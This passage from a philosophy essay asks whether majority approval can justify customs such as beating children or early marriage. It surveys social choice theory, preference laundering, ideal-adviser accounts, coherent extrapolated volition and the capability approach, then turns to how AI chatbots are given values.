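The other reply is that people talk before they vote. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, model a voter as adding up her evidence for and against a proposal. Suppose three villagers are asked whether beatings make children obedient, with positive numbers standing for evidence that they do. Ana and Boris both remember an orderly school that used beatings (+2). Boris has also taught a class in which beatings made matters worse (−1). Carla has gone through ten years of punishment records and found no effect (−3).

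| | Evidence | Total | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +2 | +2 | Yes |
| Boris | +2, −1 | +1 | Yes |
| Carla | −3 | −3 | No |

The majority votes yes, but the evidence in the village adds up to 2 − 1 − 3 = −2, so anyone who had all of it would vote no. The vote gave the wrong result because it counted the same memory twice and gave Carla's records no more weight than Ana's recollection. If the three tell one another everything they know, they will all vote no.

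Dietrich and Spiekermann find that discussion reliably helps by giving more evidence to people who have little and by letting people combine pieces of evidence that mean little separately. But it can also make a group rely even more heavily on evidence that was already widespread, if some evidence is much easier than the rest to pass on or take in. This effect can be large enough to make the majority less reliable than it was before the discussion. What everybody learned as a child is probably the easiest evidence to pass on, while ten years of records take patience to explain, so a village meeting might mainly persuade Carla that she has misread her records.

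In the simple version of the model, evidence from every source also tends to point towards the truth. Deliberation helps a community much less if its members all learned the same false things, because they have little to tell one another that would correct the error.

Mill trusted discussion because he thought human judgment can be relied on only because people can correct their mistakes, and only while they have the means to do so. By that standard, a 60 percent majority in a village where Carla can publish her records, and where some classes have tried going without beatings, is better evidence than a 90 percent majority in a village that punishes people for raising the subject. An outsider can check which sort of village it is without first deciding whether beatings are wrong.

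### Majorities that contradict one another

Majorities can be inconsistent even when every voter is consistent. Suppose the school has three governors, who agree that it should stop beating children if and only if beatings harm them and do not improve discipline.

| | Do beatings harm children? | Are they useless for discipline? | Should the school give them up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First governor | Yes | No | No |
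| Second governor | No | Yes | No |
| Third governor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority can accept each of two reasons, and everyone can agree that together they establish a conclusion, while a majority still rejects that conclusion. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts. On a panel of three judges, two may find that there was a valid contract, and a different two that the defendant's conduct was a breach, while only one accepts both findings and would hold the defendant liable. In another example, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. A majority accepts each of three points, that the danger is serious, that the guard would work and that they can bear the loss of pay, yet all three workers vote against buying it.

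If the governors vote only on the reasons and accept whatever follows, the beatings stop, but if they vote only on the conclusion, the beatings continue, so whoever chooses the method decides the outcome. Replacing majority rule with a more sophisticated procedure doesn't remove the difficulty. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent collective judgments if it has to accept any combination of consistent individual views, count all members equally and treat every question in the same way.

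This is a problem for anyone who hopes to find a community's values by counting its members' views. The more careful relativists tell the school's director to follow the standards the villagers hold rather than what they want. But if the villagers' standards are whatever the majority accepts on each question, those standards may contradict one another even though each villager's own standards are consistent.

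Estlund replies that a group can make decisions without having judgments of its own. A patient who consults a panel of doctors needn't care whether the panel's majority votes are consistent with each other, as long as voting is the best way to find the right treatment. This seems right about decisions, but it doesn't help someone who wanted to know what the community believes.

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that the difficulty applies to preferences as well as judgments. Suppose a third school system, C, joins A and B, and three voters rank them ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever system the country picks, a majority would rather have another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With more than two options, no procedure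 can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, letting no single person dictate the result, and comparing each pair of options solely by how people rank those two. The political scientist William Riker concluded that government by the will of the people is an illusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen drew the milder conclusion that a good social choice needs more information than rankings contain. Cycles also arise only when people's preferences vary enough, so a community whose schools have made everyone's rankings alike will rarely face one, but its agreement is also weaker evidence that it has chosen well.

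### Legitimate decisions that may be wrong

Parents who disagree about whether a school should beat children need a way to decide that they can all live with, because the school opens on Monday even if nobody knows the right answer. A vote gives each parent an equal say and settles the dispute peacefully, and the losers can try again next year. If the parents agreed beforehand to abide by the result, that is another reason to accept it. None of these reasons bears on whether beating children is right. A mother who voted against it can consistently say that the decision is wrong and that she will not try to overturn it by force.

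David Enoch, in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, distinguishes two things that a fair procedure might give a state. One is permission to issue and enforce its commands, and the other is the power to create a duty to obey them. Neither requires the commands to be good.

Estlund compares democratic laws to jury verdicts. After a proper trial, a jailer who privately believes the prisoner is innocent shouldn't let him go, and neighbours who are sure that an acquitted man is guilty shouldn't punish him themselves. The verdict binds them even if the jury was mistaken, but it wouldn't if the court had chosen it at random. Trials have moral force partly because evidence, cross-examination and deliberation make juries fairly good at telling the guilty from the innocent. On Estlund's view, which he calls epistemic proceduralism, a law's legitimacy comes from the procedure that produced it and not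 from its correctness, but the procedure has to be better than chance at finding good laws.

He argues for this last condition by pointing out that if only fairness mattered, we could settle elections by tossing a coin. A coin toss treats everyone equally, since no one can affect the outcome, and it costs much less than an election. Since hardly anyone would accept this, there must be more to democracy than fairness, and he suggests that we expect people's views to be at least somewhat intelligent.

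The coin-toss objection works well against the argument from equal chances, but less well against the argument from an equal say. People may want a hearing on matters that affect them even if their judgment is no better than chance, and a coin toss doesn't give them one. A coin toss is also a poor way to keep the peace when nine people in ten are on the same side. Still, if voters were reliably worse than chance at avoiding injustice, its victims would take little comfort from having had an equal say.

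If Estlund is right, cultural conditioning affects a vote's legitimacy as well as its value as evidence. He judges the procedure as a whole, so one bad law doesn't cancel the duty to obey. But if a society's schools had taught most people contempt for a minority, it might have no procedure that did better than chance on questions about that minority. Estlund also accepts that some laws are too unjust to bind anyone. The winning side therefore can't answer the minority's complaint just by citing the vote count.

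Consent is a weaker basis for democratic authority than it looks, because most people never agreed to live under their government. Estlund argues that they are bound anyway, because it would have been wrong to refuse if asked. Their duty then depends much more on how good the arrangement is than on whether they actually agreed to it.

The rules of voting need a defence too. If every adult's vote counts equally, for example, a villager who thinks that elders should have more say will object. The villages can't justify equal votes by holding a vote under that same rule. They have to give reasons for it, as they would for a school system.

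### The tyranny of the majority

Mill observed that terms like "self-government" obscure who governs whom. In practice, the will of the people is the will of the largest or most active part of them, which may want to oppress the rest. He therefore argued for limits on what any majority may do, however fairly it came to power. He held that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others, and never merely because most people dislike what she does or think something else would be better for her.

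He worried at least as much about pressure that involves no law. Public opinion, he wrote, leaves "fewer means of escape" than many kinds of political oppression and can prevent people from developing characters that differ from the prevailing one. This makes votes less reliable as evidence. A majority that can discourage dissent while people are growing up will face fewer dissenters at the next election, but its larger share of the vote will not be new evidence that it is right.

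Mill's limit doesn't decide every question, because people disagree about what counts as harm. Parents who favour beating think it prevents harm by keeping children out of trouble. But under Mill's limit, 60 percent approval isn't enough to justify beating. Its supporters have to produce evidence about what it does to children, which the other 40 percent can examine.

### Who gets a vote

The children can't vote on the beatings, although they are the ones being beaten. There are reasons not to give small children the vote, but excluding them means that the people with the most at stake don't have an equal say.

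The same difficulty arises with people outside the group that votes. Suppose a town of 1,000 voters decides by 600 to 400 to dam a river, and all 800 adults who live downstream oppose the dam. Across the whole valley, the dam loses by 1,200 to 600. The townspeople can't settle which count matters by voting on it, since they would first have to decide who may take part in that vote. Formal theories of voting don't settle it either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow's problem arises only after somebody has fixed the list of people whose preferences count.

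Giving a vote to everyone the decision affects is better than relying on the town's boundary. But people downstream will be affected only if the town builds the dam, so the vote has to include everyone whom any option might affect. For a large decision, that could be almost anyone. People also disagree about what counts as being affected. A man in the next valley may be distressed to learn that children are being beaten, and it isn't obvious whether his distress entitles him to a vote.

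Future people can't vote, and over a long enough period they may greatly outnumber those who can. An official could speak for them, but she can't ask them what they want. She could try to predict it, but if the decision concerns schools, what they want will depend partly on what today's voters choose, and whichever option wins, its graduates may approve of it. Counting future people's preferences therefore isn't possible even as a fair procedure, and somebody has to use another standard. The official would do better to consider their interests, such as clean water and the ability to read. Mill thought that silencing an opinion robs posterity as well as the living, which suggests that one thing voters owe later generations is the ability to find out that the vote was a mistake and to reverse it.

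### Choosing by vote or by expertise

If majorities are so fallible, one alternative is to let experts decide. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) compares the two approaches for choosing the rules an artificial intelligence system should follow. In a democratic approach, the people the system affects choose the rules, while in an "epistocratic" one, those choosing defer to ethical theories or to experts in ethics.

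Reasonable people disagree about what is right, and even about whether there is a single right answer. If anyone could prove that certain rules were correct, the proof would justify imposing them. Without such a proof, imposing rules needs another justification, and supporters of democracy hope to provide a political one by giving everyone affected a say.

Either authority or coercion could be what needs justifying. Someone with legitimate authority, such as a teacher, can give others reasons to act by instructing them, while someone with coercive power can restrict what others are free to do. Steingrüber and Baum think coercion is the more pressing worry for AI. An assistant that refuses to order meat may have prevented its user from getting what he wants, even though it hasn't commanded him to do anything. If so, the people who chose its rules are coercing him, and the assistant is only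 the means they use.

To turn this worry into a case for democracy, its supporters have to show that an AI's rules can coerce people, that this coercion would otherwise be unjustified, that choosing the rules democratically would justify it, and that letting experts choose them couldn't avoid the problem. Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties with all four claims. A user who can easily switch to another assistant or get what they want elsewhere isn't being coerced, any more than a customer is by a shop that sells only vegan food. Experts could therefore avoid coercing people by ensuring that several differently designed systems are available. And if people disagree deeply, the rules they all accept may be too few to regulate anything, while adding more would bring the coercion back.

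The argument from choice works for the person choosing, but less well for others affected by the choice. If parents can pick between a school that beats children and one that doesn't, neither school coerces the parents, but the children at the first school are no better off. When a rule mainly protects third parties, offering a range of providers can't replace deciding what the rule should be.

Experts might also justify their judgement by maximising expected choiceworthiness, a method for acting under moral uncertainty that Steingrüber and Baum mention. It weighs each moral view by how likely it is to be true and how much is at stake if it is. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that beating is slightly beneficial (+1) and a 40 percent chance that it is a serious wrong (−10), and that stopping it counts as 0. The expected value of beating is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4, so the school should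 stop, even though the view that favours beating is more likely to be true. A simple vote counts how many people hold each view but doesn't account for what happens if they are wrong. However, somebody has to estimate the 60 percent and the −10, and that person's upbringing may influence those estimates too.

### Whether experts escape conditioning

Experts in ethics know more of the arguments than most people and have usually had to answer objections, both of which are advantages by Mill's standard. But their education has been unusually uniform. For example, the philosopher G. A. Cohen's contemporaries tended to take their graduate school's side on the analytic/synthetic distinction. American graduates also seem to adopt different moral attitudes depending on what they studied.

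The jury theorem applies to a panel of experts as well as to an electorate, and shared errors limit the panel's accuracy in the same way. Suppose the experts' shared training misleads them on only two questions out of ten. A large panel will then be right at most 80 percent of the time. That is better than the single village's 70 percent and slightly better than the 78 percent for three villages with different upbringings, but worse than the 84 percent for five. These invented figures show that a group with more competent members can be right less often than a more varied one, and that recruiting more experts from the same universities won't help, but they don't show which group does better in reality.

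It is also hard to tell who the moral experts are. Patients can judge doctors partly by whether people recover, but moral judgments have no comparable test. If the community picks experts it already agrees with, their agreement is no further evidence that the community is right. If existing experts pick them, only people with the same training vouch for that training. Mill remarked in *On Liberty* that most eminent men of every past generation held opinions later known to be false. He is an example himself, because the same book defends liberty against the majority but calls despotism a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", provided that it aims at their improvement and achieves it.

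Expertise alone doesn't entitle anyone to rule. Estlund calls the inference from knowing best to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy". Having the correct religious views, for example, doesn't entitle someone to govern people who reasonably doubt that those views are correct. In his view, a justification for rule needn't satisfy people who think their own race has a right to rule others, but it has to be acceptable to a wide range of people, including many who are mistaken. No particular group's claim to moral expertise is likely to pass that test. Deciding which objections count is itself a moral judgment, which a society can get wrong, though it seems less risky than choosing a ruling class.

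Steingrüber and Baum conclude that democratic choice and expert choice may each be insufficient alone, and suggest combining them. For example, people affected by a decision could identify the considerations that matter to them, and experts could add any they had missed. In the villages, parents and children could describe what the beatings are like and what they are for, and someone like Carla could report whether they work. This would catch factual mistakes and neglected interests, but it is less likely to catch a moral error that the parents and the experts share.

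### Agreement among people formed alike

Suppose the vote had been unanimous. If the villagers' shared upbringing determines their answer, and leads them to the right one on seven questions out of ten, then someone who began with no opinion should be 70 percent confident that they are right. Asking all of them should make her no more confident than asking one, because they were all taught the same answer. If three equally reliable villages with separate upbringings gave the same answer, the chance that it was correct would be 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or about 93 percent.

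Agreement between people shaped by different cultures is therefore much stronger evidence, but it extends to fewer questions. Nearly all societies praise helping one's family and returning favours, but they disagree about which obligation comes first. Even their agreement may have a common source, such as human nature or the needs of any group that has to cooperate, so agreement among sixty societies shouldn't be counted as sixty independent pieces of evidence.

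Unanimity among people with the same upbringing still has practical value. It leaves no defeated minority among the voters and makes a rule easier to keep. It may also reflect long experience of local conditions, which should interest an outsider. But it leaves no dissenters to point out a mistake. Mill noted that even the Catholic Church, which he called the most intolerant of churches, heard a "devil's advocate" before declaring anyone a saint. A unanimous village could similarly ask someone who grew up elsewhere to make the best case against its custom, and let one class try the alternative for a year. If the villagers then had good answers, they would have support for the custom that a unanimous vote alone could not provide.

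## Standards that go beyond current preferences

Someone who thinks a village's approval can't justify its customs needs another standard to judge them by. Many philosophers would still start from people's preferences but correct them, by excluding some or by working out what people would want with more information or after long reflection. Others would start from what people are able to do, or from their rights. These proposals are easier to compare when applied to the same case.

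Suppose that families in a village marry their daughters at about fourteen, and that 80 of the 100 adults approve, for different reasons.

| Adults | View of early marriage |
|---|---|
| 25 | Approve, because they think first births are safest in the early teens |
| 30 | Approve, because a girl who waits won't find a good husband while other families marry theirs early |
| 5 | Approve, because they like a daughter-in-law who is too young to stand up to them |
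| 20 | Approve, because they think honour requires a girl to marry as soon as she can |
| 20 | Disapprove |

The 25 are mistaken, because childbirth is more dangerous for girls in their early teens than for women in their twenties. In this village, marriage also ends a girl's schooling. Mina, who is thirteen, has no vote. Her mother married at fourteen, and Mina says she wants to do the same.

### Laundering preferences

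A utilitarian who looks only at how much satisfaction people get can't distinguish feeding a starving person from indulging a sadist. The usual remedy is to give people rights, which rule out certain results after everyone's preferences are counted. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, would rather leave nasty preferences out of the count. He thinks a government that weighs a bully's wish to humiliate someone disrespects the victim, even if it then forbids the humiliation.

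Goodin looks within people's own preferences for reasons to exclude some of them. A choice may not reflect what someone prefers, because she lacked information or had only bad options. People also have preferences about their preferences; a smoker may wish he didn't want to smoke. Some preferences imply others. A driver who refuses to wear a seat belt has plans that depend on his staying alive, so a policymaker could give more weight to the plans than to the refusal.

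In the village, removing the 5 who want a submissive daughter-in-law leaves 75 for early marriage and 20 against. Correcting the mistake about childbirth changes 25 people's minds, making it 50 to 45. The 30 who worry about husbands choose early marriage only because other families do. If asked whether everyone should wait, they would say yes, leaving 20 for early marriage and 75 against.

Most of that reversal relies on values the villagers already hold, but the exclusion of the 5 doesn't. Goodin takes one reason for excluding them from Harsanyi, who argued that we care about satisfying other people's preferences out of sympathy, and that sympathy can't require us to help cause suffering. This is a good reason, but it is a moral one, and someone who thought only satisfying preferences mattered would have to count the 5. Goodin also argues that sadists enjoy degrading a person more than a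 dog only because society recognises human dignity, so they implicitly want public policy to uphold it. That seems too clever, since a woman who enjoys ordering a frightened girl about may need only the girl's fear.

The 20 who believe in honour are a harder problem because they mean no harm and haven't made a mistake about childbirth. If all 80 supporters thought as they do, laundering would leave the count at 80 to 20. Goodin could point out that these parents also want their daughters to live long and healthy lives. But giving that wish priority would respect their preferences only if they cared more about health than honour, and they may say they don't.

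Goodin thinks people also launder their own preferences when they decide things together. Anthropologists found that Thai villagers often said before a meeting on public works that they would vote one way, then voted another as arguments about the good of the community gained influence. A meeting about early marriage would probably silence the 5, because nobody wants to give a reason like theirs in public. It might strengthen the 20, whose reason the village admires. Upbringing largely determines which reasons people are ashamed to give, so open discussion is better at removing wants their culture already condemns than wants it has taught them to be proud of.

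### Adding information

People's wants often change when they learn more, and the change usually looks like progress. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) gives the example of someone who wants to see a man hanged until learning that the man is the defence lawyer, not the accused.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly confronts it with the relevant facts. The therapist supplies no values. The procedure targets conditioning directly, and *Brandt's Instrumentalism* describes it as an attempt to change associations that people learned in childhood. For example, a villager who learned disgust for unmarried girls from his mother might lose it after thinking carefully about the ones he knows.

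But he might not, and then Brandt's test would count his desire as rational. A desire can persist after he learns the facts because it fits them, or because his upbringing implanted it so deeply that facts don't affect it. So the more thorough the conditioning, the more likely the desire is to pass the test. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that the test distinguishes psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational from irrational ones. The therapy would win over the 25 in the village, but the 30 already know the facts and would still not want to wait alone. That leaves 55 for early marriage and 45 against, before we ask whether the belief in honour would survive the therapy.

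Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, proposes an adviser instead of a therapy. We imagine A+, a version of a person A who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his situation, and who never errs about how to achieve his ends. We then ask what A+ would want himself to want if he were in A's place. What A+ wants for himself would be a poor guide for A, because A+ and A have different needs. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* gives the example of someone going to the cinema, who should look up the film times even though a fully informed person would already know them.

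Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without realising it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows this, would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. In Railton's view, facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make the liquids good for him, and Lonnie-Plus picks them for that reason rather than making them good by picking them.

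David Enoch asks why we should improve people's wants before relying on them. In a passage that *Against utilitarianism* quotes, he observes that we keep a watch's batteries charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a watch with flat batteries would be just as good. Similarly, if wanting things makes them valuable, it is unclear what improving our wants would achieve.

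A defender can reply that people may have a false picture of what they want. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible. With more information, she could tell whether she wants the real marriage or only the one she imagines. This reply seems to justify giving the adviser facts about the options. It is less convincing as a reason to make the adviser calmer or kinder, because that changes what the adviser cares about.

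### Whether one informed adviser could exist

Mina's adviser would need to compare being a wife at fourteen with staying at school and perhaps becoming a teacher. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that anyone could occupy the "birds-eye point of view" this requires. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's paper, contrasts choosing a life with choosing ice cream. Someone who picks licorice over peach keeps the same tastes, but someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop. Whether she became a respected wife or a teacher, Mina might feel sorry for the self who had led the other life. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be too changeable to have a settled personality with which to prefer either.

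Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* sets out his reasons. We can judge some lives only by living them, but living one may leave us unable to judge another fairly. The adviser could live each life in turn, forget each one before the next, and recover all the memories at the end, but remembering an early marriage as someone who has also been a teacher is different from living it when one has known nothing else. Sobel also thinks this process might drive the adviser mad, or that after so much perfection she might decide the ordinary person would be better off dead. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, quotes Sobel's more general point that the limitations the theory removes help make people value things as they do.

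Rosati also argues that people may not care what their advisers want. Mina's adviser may love mathematics because she understands it, but that gives Mina no more reason to study it than an imaginary chocolate lover's advice gives someone who hates chocolate to order chocolate pie. The argument assumes that something can be good for a person only if she can care about it. Sarch (2010) rejects all five of Rosati's arguments for that view. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu 1997) answers another part of Rosati's case by counting people's ideals among the motives that the adviser starts from. That helps an adult who wants to become a better person, but it helps Mina less, because at thirteen her ideals are mostly those of her village.

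Norlin thinks that Rosati's objections show the adviser to be puzzling rather than impossible, and that they apply only to complete information. A theory could set its standard by what a person would want if she knew as much as she was capable of knowing. In practice, Mina could spend two more years at school and talk to women who married early and women who waited.

Mina's conclusion might still depend on what she had learned first. In a note, Railton suggests two reasons why his account might give fairly definite answers. One is that people's desires tend to become more alike as their beliefs do. The other holds only if the order in which people learn things makes no difference in the end, which he calls a big "if". Mina heard about honour for ten years before she heard any argument against it. If order matters, even complete information may not remove the effects of her upbringing.

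Railton's adviser also says only what is good for the person being advised. Railton accepts that some people might have an interest in things that others find wrong or repulsive. A fully informed father could gain from marrying Mina off, and his interest would then conflict with hers. Railton's account of moral rightness deals with this by counting everyone's interests equally, but that is a moral principle, not something the adviser discovers. The adviser also takes the village as it is. If a girl who waits can't find a husband and has no other way to live, Mina-Plus might tell Mina to marry at fourteen. That could be the best advice for Mina without justifying the custom.

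### Reflective equilibrium

People can also correct their moral judgments by comparing them with one another. The best-known version of this method is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). We start with the judgments we are most confident of, leaving out those we made in anger, in haste or for our own advantage. We then look for general principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, we revise whichever seems less secure, and we continue until the principles and judgments agree. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

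Suppose that Mina's uncle, one of the 20, is 95 percent sure that girls should marry at fourteen. He is also 80 percent sure that nobody should have to keep a lifelong promise they made before they could understand it, so he doesn't think boys of fourteen should be allowed to sell their land. These two views conflict. He could give up his support for early marriage or make an exception to the principle for girls. He is surer of the custom, so he makes the exception, and his views now fit together. Brandt objected that the method only rearranges people's prejudices, which is what happens in this case.

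Defenders of the method reply that the uncle has stopped too soon. In "wide" reflective equilibrium, he also has to consider rival moral theories and all relevant knowledge about the world. If he defends the exception by saying that girls understand marriage at fourteen, evidence about fourteen-year-olds could prove him wrong. He should also consider where his judgments came from. If he concludes that his village would probably have taught him to approve of early marriage whether or not it was right, he might lower his confidence in the custom to about 65 percent. If he finds that people in many other cultures share his view of promises, he can remain 80 percent confident in that view. He is now less confident in the custom than in his view of promises, so he gives up the custom.

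The genealogical argument is therefore most useful as one of the things people reflect on. But the method gives opposite results depending on how much the uncle trusts each judgment at the start, and it provides no way to determine how much trust each deserves. He may answer that he is more certain of what honour requires than of any theory about his upbringing. If his other views support this, he has reached an equilibrium, and a neighbour who reasons just as carefully may have reached a different one.

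### Coherent extrapolated volition

*What I Think, If Not Why* describes an attempt to overlay the reflective equilibria that the whole human species might reach and find what has the most coherent support. Yudkowsky (2004) gives the fullest version in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He was trying to decide what a superintelligent AI should aim at, and he didn't trust its programmers to write down the right values. He proposed that the AI work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together, and then act on those wishes where they agree. The result could include a decision to replace the procedure with a better one.

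Yudkowsky begins with individuals. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so in a sense he wants box B. Fred also wants to kill Steve, supposedly to protect other people but actually because he hates him. Yet Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and the idea would horrify him if he hated Steve less. Fred's own values therefore exclude the killing from his extrapolated volition.

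Three things can make an extrapolation less reliable. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when a person could develop in several directions. "Muddle" is self-contradiction. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Wishes are coherent when many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition.

Yudkowsky's proposal differs from majority rule in that a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. He gives no formula for weighing the two. He also wants it to take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Later in the same essay, he decides that these rules may not belong in the AI's starting design, because they could make it too hard to replace that design with a better one.

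Yudkowsky gives more weight to wishes that people hold with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy, which is risky where upbringing is the problem. Drilling children in a doctrine and attaching pride and shame to it is likely to produce both. The extrapolation is supposed to remove feelings that people would disown on reflection, such as Fred's hatred, but the 20 villagers are proud of their feelings about honour, so it may leave those in place.

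Perhaps the villagers would change their minds if they had matured further alongside everyone else. But their agreement wouldn't show that they had learned anything, since a view can also become dominant just because its holders pass it on more effectively. Yudkowsky answers that the extrapolation may leave out influences that people judge not worth following, such as a search for the most appealing trash television. That makes sense, but it requires judging which influences improve people.

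If people who grew up differently don't converge, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open until they decide. If their wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, he wants it to shut down safely and visibly rather than guess. Both responses are better than inventing an agreement, but neither settles what should happen to Mina next year, and the custom will continue unless someone stops it. Leaving options open might favour waiting, because a girl who is unmarried at fourteen can still marry at eighteen, while one who has left school to have a child can't get those years back. But the villagers could reply that they want to keep their way of life open as an option.

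*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* points out that Yudkowsky's proposal is a way of finding out what is valuable rather than a definition of value, so it can tolerate some error. The paper suggests a parliament of many possible versions of one person, who would vote and make trades. This would deal with Sobel's worry that a person's informed selves may disagree. The members would need careful selection, though, because in Mina's case the proportion of wives to teachers among them might decide the vote.

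Yudkowsky defends including everyone by asking what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building such an AI and feared making a terrible mistake. It would be useless for either side to tell the other to adopt its values. He thinks the best advice both sides could accept is to extrapolate all of humanity. This is a good argument from fairness, but it works only on people who admit they might be wrong. He also concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He doesn't want to extrapolate each person separately, for example, partly because an infant's own mind may contain no wish to become a human adult. Somebody therefore has to decide which changes count as growing up, and the villagers and Mina's teachers would disagree.

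### Capabilities and human rights

The approaches so far start from what people want or believe. Their appeal comes from the intuition, described in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, that a standard for judging someone's life shouldn't be completely alien to her own goals. Nussbaum relies much less on this connection to a person's goals. Her list has ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with others; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment. To apply it, we ask whether each person has these capabilities to an adequate degree.

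Early marriage in the village fails this test on health, education and control over one's own body. Mina's enthusiasm doesn't change that, and neither would the approval of all 100 adults. Nussbaum generally wants adults to choose which capabilities to use, but she accepts that children may have to go to school so that they can make such choices later.

Human rights law also rules out forced and child marriage. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights requires the "free and full consent" of both spouses and gives the right to marry to men and women "of full age". Under the UN's 1979 convention on discrimination against women, a child's marriage has no legal effect.

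Conditioning can still influence what goes on the list. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, warns that if a community chooses its own list, people who have learned to expect little may leave out things they could have had. Mina's neighbours might well leave out secondary school for girls. People may also fail to use a capability they have. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of a group of British people born in 1970, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education did so. Robeyns also quotes a more sceptical researcher, David Clark, who finds only limited support for the claim that people adapt to deprivation, so it isn't safe to assume that a community's list is too short.

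If a philosopher writes the list instead, the community can ask why her upbringing should matter more than theirs. Herskovits made that complaint about universal rights in 1947. A Saudi delegate made it about the marriage article when the United Nations debated the Universal Declaration the following year, saying that the drafters had mostly considered Western standards. But Shaista Ikramullah, a delegate from Pakistan, supported the article because she saw it as a way to fight child and forced marriage. Both delegates came from Muslim countries, so the dispute was not between the West and everyone else. The standard also condemns some Western customs. For example, England let sixteen-year-olds marry with their parents' consent until 2023.

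A better reply for defenders of rights is that people from different traditions can accept the same rights for different reasons. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus, and Nussbaum hopes her list will gain one. The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in UNESCO's survey on human rights, reported that its contributors agreed on the rights as long as nobody asked them why. A Muslim jurist might oppose Mina's marriage because a valid contract needs the bride's consent, a Kantian because her family is using her, and a utilitarian because of the deaths in childbirth. A mistake in one of these arguments wouldn't affect the other two, so their agreement is better evidence than unanimity within one tradition.

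Agreement among traditions is stronger evidence when the traditions are more separate. Two of the most influential drafters of the Universal Declaration, Charles Malik of Lebanon and Peng Chun Chang of China, had doctorates from Harvard and Columbia. Diplomats may also sign declarations for political reasons. And the consensus is vague about when a girl may marry, which is where the village most needs precision. The Declaration doesn't say how old "full age" is, and a girl who has never heard of any other life may sincerely consent to marry at fourteen.

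### What the procedures decide

The table compares the verdicts on early marriage in the original village and in one where all 80 supporters approve because of honour. "End" means that girls should wait.

| Standard | Original village | All 80 believe in honour | Judgment it has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current approval | Keep, 80 to 20 | Keep, 80 to 20 | Approval is enough |
| Laundering | End, 75 to 20 | Keep, 80 to 20 | Which wants to exclude |
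| Brandt's therapy | Keep, 55 to 45 | Keep, if the belief survives | Surviving the facts is enough |
| Railton's adviser | End, if all families can wait together | Depends on which informed self advises | Whose interests count, and how much |
| Reflective equilibrium | Probably end | Could go either way | How far to trust each starting judgment |
| Extrapolated volition | Probably end | No verdict, if people don't converge | Who is included, and what counts as growing up |
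| Capabilities and rights | End | End | What belongs on the list |

If villagers approve of the custom because of a factual mistake or because they fear being the only family to wait, several procedures can provide a case against it based on the villagers' own values. But if their approval comes from a sincere belief about honour, only standards based on capabilities and rights firmly rule the custom out, because those standards don't depend on what the villagers believe. A bad list of capabilities or rights would be just as firm, so firmness isn't evidence that the list is right.

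Each of these standards requires a further value judgment, but some of those judgments are easier to defend than others. Most of the procedures lead to the conclusion that the custom is wrong only if we assume that Mina's own life counts, and not only her family's standing. Many of the 20 probably accept this already, since they would say that an honourable marriage is good for her. If so, they have to consider how early marriage affects girls' health, and whether women who married at fourteen say in private that they would choose it again. Someone who thinks that only the family's honour matters can ignore that evidence, but then needs a reason that Mina could also accept.

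## Whose values AI systems are trained to follow

The developer of an AI chatbot has to pick a moral standard even if philosophers never agree on one, because people will ask the chatbot moral questions as soon as they can use it. A father may ask, for example, whether to smack his six-year-old son for talking back. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, cite a UNICEF estimate that about 30 percent of adults worldwide think raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and in some countries a majority do. Refusing to answer is also a choice, because it leaves the father with whatever he already believed.

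### From ratings to behaviour

A chatbot begins as a language model, which learns from an enormous collection of writing to predict how a text continues. At this stage it can continue a letter from a strict Victorian father as readily as a leaflet by a child psychologist. To make it answer as an assistant, most developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

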